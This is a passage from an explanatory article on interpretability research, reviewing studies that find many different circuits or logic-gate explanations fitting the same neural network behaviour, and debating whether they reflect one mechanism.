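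Each subnetwork also had many possible interpretations. A network can calculate XOR as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A", and these use different intermediate steps. Méloux and colleagues looked for ways to label each neuron as a logic gate that fitted its activations, and found an average of 536 consistent labellings per subnetwork. The number of explanations grew rapidly with the size of the network and fell when they trained one network to compute several functions.

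Some of the 85 subnetworks may differ only by an edge that does nothing, and XOR is an easy test to pass because it has only four possible inputs. The researchers therefore also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. That network is still far from a language model. The researchers acknowledge that the problem might shrink at scale, but argue that someone would have to show that it does.

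They also discuss whether having many explanations is a problem. Any circuit that lets us predict or control the model may be good enough if that is the goal. But if the goal is to learn how the model reached its answer, incompatible circuits can't all be right. Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't settle which one is right, because several may be equally small, and one extra node is a weak reason to reject a different explanation.

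Yavuz found that separate groups of neurons in a language model can each change the same answer. The questions took two steps, such as finding the main character of *The Lion King*, Simba, and then his enemy, Scar. In three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, Yavuz replaced the activations of 12 neurons with their values on the first-step question alone. In 28 of 32 cases, the model then preferred the intermediate answer, such as "Simba". Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons and found that in 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common were each enough to change the preference.

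Separate subsets were more common when the model had been unsure. They existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the right answer led by less than 4 logits, and in 4 of the 13 where it led by more, although Yavuz chose that cutoff after seeing some of the results. Part of the effect was also disruption, because values from an unrelated two-step question reduced the lead almost enough to reverse it. A group of neurons that can overturn an answer also isn't necessarily a circuit that produces one.

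Different circuits can reflect the same mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* used ACDC to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia models on a task of copying a token from earlier in the text. The circuits differed between prompts with common tokens and prompts with rare ones, and also between repeated runs on tokens of similar frequency. But edges found only with rare tokens helped just as broadly with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the edges shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance. The paper concludes that each search picks one of many interchangeable subgraphs. As a check, it applied the same tests to small models trained to use two different rules, and the tests detected the difference.

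According to the paper, researchers can miss such variation because many studies test a circuit by keeping every outgoing edge of each selected component, not just the edges the search selected. Keeping the extra edges raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, so circuits with quite different edges could all look accurate.

Mahale disputes that the Mary-and-John circuits are interchangeable. Any two of them were both right or both wrong on about 60% of prompts, but their accuracies alone would produce nearly all of this agreement. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.015, so the circuits' mistakes overlapped little more than they would by chance.

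That is weaker evidence of different mechanisms than it seems. A third of Mahale's circuits had only 10 edges, and the smallest circuits were right about half the time, so many hadn't captured the behaviour at all. The most accurate circuits were right on about 95% of prompts and agreed with each other on about 92%. Their kappa is still near zero because two circuits that accurate would agree on 90.5% of prompts even if their errors were unrelated. But a few scattered errors could arise if the circuits share a mechanism and are each missing some of its edges. Mahale also changed the method itself, including the ablation and the metric, which can change what the circuit has to do. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* used one method, changing the tokens and repeating the search.
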